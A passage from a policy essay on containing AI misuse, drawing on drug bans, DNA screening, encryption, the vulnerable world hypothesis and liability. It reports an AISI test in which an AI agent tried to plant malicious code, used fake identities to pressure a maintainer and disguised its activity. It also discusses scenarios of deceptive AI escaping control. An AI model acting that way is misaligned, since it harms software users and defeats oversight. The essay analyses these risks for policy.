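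The timing makes it hard to credit the effect-based ban with all of this. In May 2010 Ireland banned more than 100 substances by name, and about half the shops closed at once. The others sold unlisted drugs until the effect-based law came into force in late August. Hospital admissions had begun to fall in June. *Headshop legislation and changes in drug-related psychiatric admissions* (Dillon, 2019) estimates that drug-related psychiatric admissions began to fall in July, with a margin of error from February 2010 to April 2011. Neither set of hospital records identifies the drug taken. The Irish evidence is therefore good support for closing the shops, but weaker support for doing so with an effect-based law. That law's clearest contribution was to stop the remaining shops from restocking with unlisted drugs.

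Ireland's ban also did not keep new drugs out for good. O'Mahony, Lanigan and colleagues (2026), in *Novel substance, same old problems*, examined 214 admissions for psychosis at a Galway hospital. In 28 of them, the patient had previously used HHC, a partly synthetic cannabinoid that had become widely available in Ireland. This shows that a drug can still spread under a law that covers nearly everything, though it does not prove that HHC caused the psychosis.

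### Prisoners and homeless people

Drug use in prison rose even though the British Act banned possession there. In Scotland, 18% of prisoners surveyed in 2017 said they had taken the banned drugs in prison, up from 11% in 2015. Over the same period, the share who said they had taken them before going to prison fell from 27% to 18%. In English prisons and other secure settings, the number of adults in treatment for these drugs rose by a third in a year.

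Part of the rise in treatment may reflect better detection, because prisons added these drugs to their random tests in September 2016. Prisoners also had reasons unrelated to head shops for choosing synthetic cannabinoids. Deen and colleagues point out that the drugs give off little smell, do not show up on standard drug tests and offer an escape from intolerable surroundings.

The results for homeless people varied by place. In Exeter, the share of a small group of homeless users who took the drugs regularly fell from 61% in July 2016 to 25% the following February. But drug workers in about half the areas surveyed said the Act had made no difference to vulnerable users.

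### The critics' reading

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims but had not stopped new drugs from appearing. Government laboratories found eight substances new to Britain in the year after the Act, as many as in the year before. Makers sell worldwide, so a British ban removes only part of their reason to design new drugs. Fewer kinds were in circulation, however. A Welsh testing service identified 73 new psychoactive substances in the 12 months after the Act, down from 128.

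Campaigners for drug law reform read the same review as an admission of failure. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* stresses that the trade had moved to dealers and that the government could not say whether overall drug use had fallen, because people might have switched to other drugs. It also says that use among homeless people had not fallen, though the review's evidence on this was mixed. In The Conversation, critics who had predicted many of these problems while the bill was in Parliament argued that the harm was now concentrated among prisoners and homeless people. They thought people who could no longer buy stimulants in shops might have turned to cocaine and ecstasy dealers instead.

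The two sides mostly disagree about which users matter most. The household survey, which shows the greatest success, excludes people in prison and people sleeping on the street.

### Deaths before and after the Act

In England and Wales, deaths involving drugs covered by the Act fell from 42 in the year before it to 30 in the year after. In Scotland they rose from 125 to 304. Most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative related to Valium that people usually took with heroin or methadone. One year is too short a period to judge the Act by, especially with numbers as small as those for England and Wales.

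Deen and colleagues compared drug deaths in the three years before the Act and the three years after it, using reports that coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland send voluntarily to a national programme. Deaths in which laboratories found a drug that was still uncontrolled when the Act began rose from 91 to 202, an increase of 122% (the paper gives 222%, which is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one). Other drug deaths reported to the programme rose by 8%.

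Homeless people also made up more of the dead, accounting for 2 of the earlier deaths and 24 of the later ones. Deaths among people with no history of drug abuse fell from 19 to 14, even as the total more than doubled. This fits the survey results, since the Act seems to have put off casual users more than heavy ones.

The study does not show that the Act caused deaths to double. Detections of two synthetic cannabinoids, 5F-ADB and AB-FUBINACA, rose from 6 to 128, a larger increase than the total increase in deaths. These drugs were also spreading in other countries, and British laboratories were getting better at finding them. The study also excludes drugs that Britain had listed before May 2016, so it leaves out much of the earlier wave of stimulants.

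*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) includes those older drugs in its count. It reports 114 detections of new stimulants in 2015 alone, compared with 36 in the narrower count for the three years before the Act. After 2015, the broader count averaged about 40 a year.

### Bans in the producing country

Rock and colleagues tried to work out whose laws had made the difference. For deaths reported to the same programme from 2007 to 2022, they compared the number of times laboratories detected each drug with the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations controls. They ran no statistical tests because the laws came too close together to separate their effects formally. Their case therefore depends on timing, and is most persuasive where Britain and China acted in different years.

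| Drug | Banned in Britain | Banned in China | Detections in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone (stimulant) | 2010 | 2015 | 34 in 2015, 7 in 2016 |
| 3-FPM (stimulant) | 2016 | 2021 | 6 in 2015, 2 in 2016, 1 in 2017 |
| 5F-ADB (cannabinoid) | 2016 | 2018 | 8 in 2016, 50 in 2018, 5 in 2019 |
| AB-FUBINACA (cannabinoid) | 2016 | 2015 | 0 in 2015, 19 in 2018, 3 in 2019 |
| Four fentanyl variants | Before 2015 | 2015 | 3 in 2015, 18 in 2017, 3 in 2018 |
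| All synthetic cannabinoids | 2016 | 2021 (most families) | 112 in 2021, 14 in 2022 |

The clearest effect was on synthetic cannabinoids. Selling any of them had been illegal in Britain since 2016, yet detections reached 112 in 2021. China banned most of the known families in May 2021, and British detections fell to 14 in 2022. Detections of ordinary cannabis stayed at about 510 in both years, so a general drop in testing or reporting cannot explain the fall. Some of the fall may not be real, because laboratories can miss replacements they do not yet know to look for. Three of the 14 detections already involved compounds outside the Chinese ban, including an unfinished precursor that escaped the law much as an unfinished gun frame does.

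China's earlier bans on individual cannabinoids achieved much less. In the year after China banned 5F-ADB, detections of it fell by 45, but detections of three newer compounds rose from 4 to 49. AB-FUBINACA spread in Britain after China had banned it. Banning one compound at a time was therefore not enough, even in the producing country, and neither was Britain's much broader ban while foreign factories kept supplying the market. The collapse came when China itself adopted a broad ban.

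The evidence on stimulants is mixed. Mephedrone supports China's ban as the explanation, because the drug had been illegal in Britain for years and the 2016 Act did not change that. Detections fell from 46 to 25 after the original British ban, then crept up until China acted. But 3-FPM almost vanished around the time the British shops closed, five years before China banned it, though the numbers are tiny. Many other stimulants declined between China's ban in October 2015 and the British Act seven months later, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Ecstasy and cocaine were also becoming purer, which gave users a reason to go back to them.

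The opioid figures are less convincing. Laboratories detected carfentanil, an extremely strong relative of fentanyl, in 51 deaths in 2017, the year China banned it, and in none afterwards. But those deaths could have come from a few dealers whose stock ran out. The four fentanyl variants in the table became more common after China banned them. Rock and colleagues suggest this was due to weak enforcement, production elsewhere or old stocks, but have no direct evidence for any of these.

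United Nations controls had no clear effect of their own. They work only when countries write them into national law, and Britain had usually acted already. The stimulant PMMA, for example, had disappeared from the British figures two years before its international ban in 2016.

### Cocaine and nitazenes

Cocaine detections rose by 90% in the three years before 2015 and by 87% in the three years after, so there is no sign that the British Act sped up the increase. Rock and colleagues suggest that the Act sent stimulant users back to cocaine, which is more likely to kill them. Some users certainly switched, as drug workers reported at the time, but cheaper and purer cocaine better explains most of the trend.

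Replacement among opioids is more worrying. China banned all fentanyl variants as a group in 2019. Isotonitazene, a nitazene, then appeared in 17 British deaths in 2021 and also became rare after China banned it that year. Other nitazenes took its place, and the group spread widely in Britain in 2023. The restrictions on fentanyls may have encouraged this, but Afghan heroin had also become scarcer, which would have given dealers a reason to look for a substitute anyway. Britain and China both banned nitazenes as a group in 2025, and figures on deaths since then are not yet available.

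### Closing sellers while production stays cheap

A ban on the visible sellers of a harmful AI tool would probably also work best on casual users. People who keep using drugs after a ban mostly harm themselves, but people who keep using a harmful AI tool harm others, and one person can harm a great many. A large fall in the number of users may therefore bring a much smaller fall in damage. Counting only closed websites would not show a regulator how much damage remained, just as counting head shops did not show what was happening in prisons.

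China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids could work because British users depended on factories abroad and needed a new supply every time they ran out. Today's open-weight models also come from a small number of producers, several of them Chinese. A government that controlled those companies could slow the release of new models, though it could not withdraw the copies already in use. If people could train such models at home, there would be no producing country to act, whereas makers of synthetic drugs still have to buy chemicals and ship every batch, however cheap the drugs are.

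## Would guarding targets and physical supplies work better than guarding the model?

Most harmful plans made with AI need something from the outside world. A fraudster who clones a voice needs a bank account to receive the money and an identity to open it. A ransomware gang needs an unpatched computer, and anyone who wants to turn a genome sequence into a virus needs DNA. Governments can regulate banks, software makers and DNA suppliers without finding the model. The same precautions also work against people who never used AI. Pressure on card networks, for example, drove out sellers of counterfeit software.

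### Checking an order for DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier a sequence of chemical letters, which the supplier builds into a molecule and ships. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous pathogen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

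The supplier's software compares each order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist examines the order, and the supplier may question the customer before making the DNA. Under the standards compared in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, suppliers verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they also check that the customer is legitimate and has a good reason to want it, as a vaccine laboratory might.

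Specialist review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders, and falling DNA prices in 2009 left less money for it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that two of the largest manufacturers proposed that year to replace the specialists with automatic checks against a preselected list, which they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the companies dropped the idea within months after criticism.

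### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither American federal law, British law nor EU law makes every DNA supplier screen its orders.

| Place | Rule | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | In full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Government deciding whether to make it law |
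| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| China | No national rule | Nobody | Some large suppliers have joined a voluntary scheme |

To be approved under the American policy, suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who buy from unapproved suppliers can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchasing.

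The policy does not cover people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American human pathogen research has no federal funding. A private buyer can still order from a company that doesn't screen, and such a company has little reason to start if all its customers are private. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

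The nucleic acid synthesis industry supports such a law. In June 2026, manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A rule for everyone would help companies that screen, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening. The kit gun industry had no such reason to welcome regulation.

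Britain may follow. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) promised a decision within a year on whether to make the guidance law. Ministers were considering legislation in August, but The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) points out that Britain's impact would be limited without the other countries where DNA suppliers are concentrated. The American market has more influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and that rules covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

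### What tests of screening have found

In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. DNA suppliers have improved since then, but not enough. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supervised by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, got several suppliers to ship fragments of a dangerous virus that screening should have stopped.

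Major suppliers have commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones have done so inconsistently. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep wrongdoers from learning which suppliers are lax.

That secrecy matters a good deal. Suppose nine in ten suppliers catch a dangerous order, and an attacker approaches suppliers at random. On average, nine will refuse him before one lets the order through. If each refusal is reported, the police get nine chances to stop him, but they get none if he already knows which supplier is lax. The American government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest customers need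 that list, but an attacker can also use it to work out which companies are not approved.

NIST will test screening services and suppliers itself, whereas the previous system relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The testing should expose the weakest ones if NIST gets the money for it, which the policy does not guarantee.

Some laboratories have their own DNA printers, called benchtop synthesizers. The American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, much like the blocking software planned for 3D printers. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that this rule applies only to new machines, and that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

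An AI model might also design a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss such designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental watermark that Google DeepMind developed for AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers trace a sequence to the model that produced it. However, someone who trained a model at home would have no reason to add a watermark. Screeners will eventually have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, which is much harder than finding a match.

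Screening does not have to be perfect to be worthwhile, because an attacker who obtains DNA still faces a difficult process that requires equipment and laboratory skill. However, AI advice and automated laboratories may make that skill less important.

### Replacing encryption before someone breaks it

Defenders can also protect the target. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies told the US government before the announcement. They say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

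Both companies now plan to make their own switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

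The defenders had two advantages. The companies that found the weaknesses wanted to help fix them, and a replacement already existed. NIST had published the new standards in 2024, after a competition that began in 2016 because of a different threat. An organisation can adopt the standards without knowing how the attack works, so the companies could keep the method secret and still tell everyone what to do.

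They may not have long, because AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills. That would put a similar discovery by an open-weight model between April and July 2027, about when the two companies expect to have switched. The real gap could be longer, because AISI compared published models and the models behind this discovery are unreleased. It could also be shorter, because other researchers now know there is something to find. Millions of older devices will take much longer to replace, and switching won't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored.

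The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing such research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, others would still find the weaknesses during a pause, and defenders would know less about them.

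### The case for resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) base a general approach to AI on this kind of preparation. They argue that controlling which models exist and who can get them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm a capability does once many people have it. They distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, the threat of prison may deter the attacker, a patched network may keep him out, and offline backups let doctors keep working if he gets in.

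In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that a new capability is expensive at first and becomes cheap later. She wants governments to use the time in between to build defences. She calls this period the adaptation buffer, and it is close to what Heim and Pilz call the critical period. To stop a capability from spreading permanently, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary computing power became more common.

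In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to look beyond the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter has more information, such as the sender's address and the link in the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society depend on those companies never failing.

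Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly, because organisations take years to rebuild their work around a new technology. Defenders such as hospitals and water companies face the same delay, since they have budgets to approve and old equipment to keep running, but a criminal working alone can start using a new model the day it is released.

### Where there is nothing to guard

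A defender has to protect every target because an attacker needs only one. A hospital that promptly patches 99% of its 2,000 computers still leaves 20 that someone could break into. This disadvantage is smaller when one company can fix a flaw for everybody, as a browser maker does with an automatic update. It is also smaller when large developers search for flaws on the defenders' behalf because, as Heim and Pilz note, they can afford to run many more copies of a model. It is greatest where somebody has to visit each machine or vaccinate each person.

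Other harms require no scarce supplies. A teenager can make a sexual deepfake with a photograph and a computer, and no supplier can withhold either. Someone who harasses a former partner with AI-written messages needs only an email account. In these cases governments have to rely on removing the material, punishing the person responsible and helping the victim.

Biology is in between because screening can make an attack harder, but if one succeeds, vaccines take time to develop and hospitals have limited beds. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine development and hospital capacity, which would also help in a natural pandemic. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, Heim and Pilz recommend that governments prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of access to compute. Cheap training would remove compute control as a way to gain time for defence.

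### How long the buffer lasts

The history of DNA screening shows how slowly governments can move. The Guardian bought its DNA fragment in 2006, the first official American guidance came in 2010, and the current policy will take full effect in 2027, still without covering private buyers. That process spans 21 years, whereas open-weight models now trail the frontier by an average of four months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because governments felt little urgency for most of those years. But even the hurried switch to new encryption depends on work that began a decade ago.

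A buffer of a few months is therefore enough to deploy an existing defence, but rarely enough to invent one. Governments would have to guess which capabilities are coming and choose defences accordingly, so they would spend some of the money on threats that never appeared. Better hospitals and reliable backups are safer purchases because they are useful whatever happens.

Toner's argument also depends on the first system with a dangerous capability being expensive. If Byrnes is right that somebody will discover an algorithm that can learn on a single gaming graphics card, the first such system might be cheap enough for anyone to copy, and there would be no buffer unless its inventor kept the method secret.

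## Which harms can be contained by rules that some people will evade?

Attack services came back within weeks of police seizures, street dealers replaced head shops, and most of the big nudifiers were still online when the EU's ban took effect. Some of the harmful activity continues under all these rules. Whether such a rule is good enough depends on how much damage the remaining activity can do.

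### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a tool, and a rule stops 90% of them. If each misuse costs $100,000, losses fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and most governments would call that a success.

Now suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and that a single success would be a catastrophe. If n people still try, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n. The same rule leaves 1,000 attempts, so a catastrophe remains almost certain.

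| Share of people stopped | People left | Losses at $100,000 each | Chance of a catastrophe at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $1 billion | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | 1,000 | $100 million | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 100 | $10 million | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | $1 million | 9.6% |
| 99.99% | 1 | $100,000 | 1% |

The risk also builds up over time. If ten people get past the rule every year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 63% within a decade.

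The losses in the table assume that everyone does equal damage. If the 1,000 people who carry on had been causing half the damage, losses would fall only to $500 million. The last column assumes that everyone is equally skilled and that the attempts are independent, so one person's success or failure doesn't change another's chances.

Differences in skill matter little if a rule stops people at random, but rules rarely do. The drug bans, for example, seem to have put off casual users more than heavy ones. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people are experts who are certain to succeed, and that nobody else can. The average chance of success is still 1%, and if a rule stopped all but ten people at random, those ten would include an expert about 10% of the time. But a rule that stopped all 9,900 amateurs and none of the experts would be 99% effective and would not prevent the catastrophe, while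 stopping only the 100 experts would prevent it.

Attempts are not independent if they all rely on the same untested method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method never works and a 10% chance that it works one time in ten. The average chance of success per attempt is again 1%, but 1,000 attempts now carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and cutting them to ten lowers the risk only to 6.5%. Doubt about whether the danger is real therefore lowers the overall risk, but it also makes the rule less useful. Attempts can also affect one another, because attackers may learn from earlier failures or a failure may alert the police.

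A government can also make each attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by screening DNA orders. If each attempt's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1,000 attempts are about as dangerous as ten were before.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the catastrophic case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

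The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He argues that many cities would be destroyed, because among millions of people a few would set one off out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

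A technology can threaten civilisation without being very easy to use. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people working together need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The two projects are equally difficult, but the world could survive several of the bombs and not even one release of the germ.

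Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would act to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate the world with some future technology. He treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely, so the number needed is as likely to be between one and ten as between 100 and 1,000. Halving the group from 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed lies between those two figures, and he estimates that this would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, a rule that stopped 90% of the group would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

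Bostrom concludes that punishment is not enough against such people, even if the police were certain to catch them all. Restricting materials does not work either if they are already everywhere, as gaming graphics cards are. For general protection, a state would have to intercept people while they were still preparing. As an illustration, he imagines a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. This system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

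He calls the hypothesis an open question and leaves the dangers of such surveillance largely aside because they are well known. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to this omission. He warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios, since people can invent equally extreme ones in which stronger government is the danger. He also says he has never seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. The lack of such data is good evidence against a steady trend, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which would not show up in the data beforehand.

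*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another critique, argues that worldwide surveillance would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression can create the people surveillance is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in a Chinese novel who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and on Bostrom's assumptions doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk by only about 8%. Totalitarian rule is the more serious objection, since it would be a disaster whether or not the urn contains a black ball.

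### When the operator meant no harm

The people in Bostrom's example want to cause destruction, but an AI system that acts on its own could do damage that nobody wanted. The threat of punishment will not deter an operator who thinks her system is harmless, and if she loses control of it, she may be unable to stop it however much she fears the penalty.

A test by AISI in July 2026 shows how this can happen. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI let them use the internet to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

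In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left behind accounts and instructions that other agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity went on for about three days before AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

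Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden it to manipulate people either, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. A mistake in the setup made some tasks look impossible without breaking the rules, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

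### Who would answer in law?

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged the computers of the project's users. Nobody could prosecute or sue the model, because it is not a legal person. British law on computer damage requires an offender to know that the act is unauthorised, and the testers meant the agent to attack only a simulated network, so nobody might have been guilty of a crime even though the attack was serious.

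The victims could sue AISI for negligence, on the grounds that it gave the agents open internet access without monitoring them as they worked. AISI might answer that it could not have foreseen what happened, but anyone who runs a similar test now would find that harder to argue, because AISI has published its findings. The victims could also sue Anthropic, which would reply that AISI chose the settings and switched off the filters. No court has decided a case like this.

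The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, wants to settle such disputes in advance. He argues that nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so the law must hold people responsible instead. Anyone who created or operated a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it did. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Developers would face only ordinary fault-based liability if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

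This would give Anthropic a strong reason to ask how testers use its models. It would have less effect on a hobbyist who could not pay the damages. Aguirre himself thinks liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and he also wants licences and limits on computing power. He concedes that such limits could become largely irrelevant if developers no longer needed much compute.

Lawmakers could instead punish careless decisions, such as giving a capable agent unrestricted internet access with nobody watching it. An operator controls that decision whatever the model does later, so a penalty could influence her even if she expected no harm. But the authorities would have to find out what she had done. AISI had a security team that noticed the suspicious traffic, whereas someone running the same agent at home might never know what it had done.

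Rules on release and sale would not have helped either, because these models were not on sale in the form that AISI tested.

### One careless trainer

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a far worse version of this problem. He expects that AI built on the brain's principles would, without a breakthrough in safety research, be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live or die. He guesses that researchers would need at most about 30 person-years, and no more than two calendar years, to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far more capable than any human. Such an AI might escape onto the internet while its developers were still testing it, and be powerful enough to overpower all competitors.

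If tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system, as he expects, one careless developer might cause a catastrophe. The chance of disaster per attempt would also be much higher than the 1% in the table. At 50%, the chance of at least one disaster in ten attempts would be 99.9%. The danger would remain even if everyone strictly obeyed the law, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

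A reader replying to the post argues that weaker versions would come first and would need far more computing power. Someone with a large cluster would have built a system that could do a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Governments would then have some warning and, for a while, a large cluster to inspect. The reader estimates that programs playing the board game Go needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human players.

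That estimate is only somewhat reassuring, because if one gaming card were enough for human-level AI, 300 times as much computing would still be tiny compared with what frontier models need today. The reply is more convincing if the first versions are very inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. Byrnes doubts this because he cannot see what would hold progress back for long.

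Early systems might also rebel before they were strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a system might accept a small chance of success if it expected its developers to replace it, or might overestimate its abilities. People could then contain it and learn from the attempt. The July incident partly supports this view, since one suspicious maintainer stopped the most serious attack. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, and Byrnes is worried about a different kind of AI.

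Another reply is that defenders will have AI too, and that well-behaved systems might keep rogue ones in check, as law-abiding people have more or less done with criminals for thousands of years. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defensive research can also help attackers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many organisations struggle with even basic security, and that AI could carry out an attack in minutes, before any human could respond. Defensive AI would probably help most if the rogue system were only slightly more capable than the defenders'. Byrnes expects a much larger gap, and thinks a superintelligence could defeat weaker systems even if people had used them worldwide for years.

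### How much leakage each harm tolerates

| Harm | What one person or system that evades the rule could do | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Steal money, which a bank or insurer can sometimes repay | High |
| Biased decisions | Treat an employer's applicants unfairly until somebody notices | High for small employers, low for large ones |
| Sexual deepfakes | Cause lasting distress to one or more people | Moderate |
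| Cyberattack | Lock one company's files, or disable a hospital or power grid | Depends on the target |
| Biological weapons | Start an epidemic | Almost none if the disease spreads between people |
| Loss of control | Possibly cause a global catastrophe | Possibly none |

Fraud losses add up, so a rule that stops 90% of them prevents about 90% of the harm. Harm from biased decisions adds up in broadly the same way, but one large employer may screen more applicants than thousands of small ones. Regulators can therefore overlook some small employers if they check the large ones carefully.

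Some evasion of rules against sexual deepfakes is tolerable only in the sense that the damage grows with the number of cases and does not suddenly threaten everyone. A government that stopped most sexual deepfakes would achieve a great deal, but it would still owe help to the remaining victims, whom the rules did not protect and whose harm no payment can undo.

Cyberattacks fall into both groups. If a rule stops 9,000 of 10,000 attackers and the other 1,000 cause $100,000 of damage each, they do $100 million of damage in total. But a single attack through a widely used program could cost $10 billion, more than ten times what the rule saved. The agent in the July test was trying to get into the kind of shared software that makes such an attack possible. Police action that reduces attacks by a third is worthwhile for ordinary targets, but rules on attackers are not enough to protect power grids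 and software that millions of people use. Defenders also have to make attacks on these systems much less likely to succeed.

Biological weapons also vary in how well such rules can contain them. A poison or a disease that does not spread between people harms only those exposed to it, so stopping most attempts prevents most of the deaths. But a single successful attack with a highly contagious germ could cause a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training. AISI found in October 2026 that this was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that it might not survive fine-tuning.

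Loss of control is the hardest harm to classify as containable or not. The world could survive many incidents like the one in July if early systems are weak, but it might not survive even one if Byrnes is right. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) examines what could happen once a very capable system has enough access and permissions to escape human control, and finds that few of the possible paths stay safe for as long as the system is in use. The system's safeguards would have to hold indefinitely. If they had a 1% chance of failing each year, they would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 years.

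In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent commenting on dangerous capabilities recommends compute governance, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting, but still expects a material risk to remain as models spread. Barnett considers the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, other countries might have no way to verify that every copy was gone. He therefore thinks preventing anyone from training such a model would be far easier than containing it afterwards.
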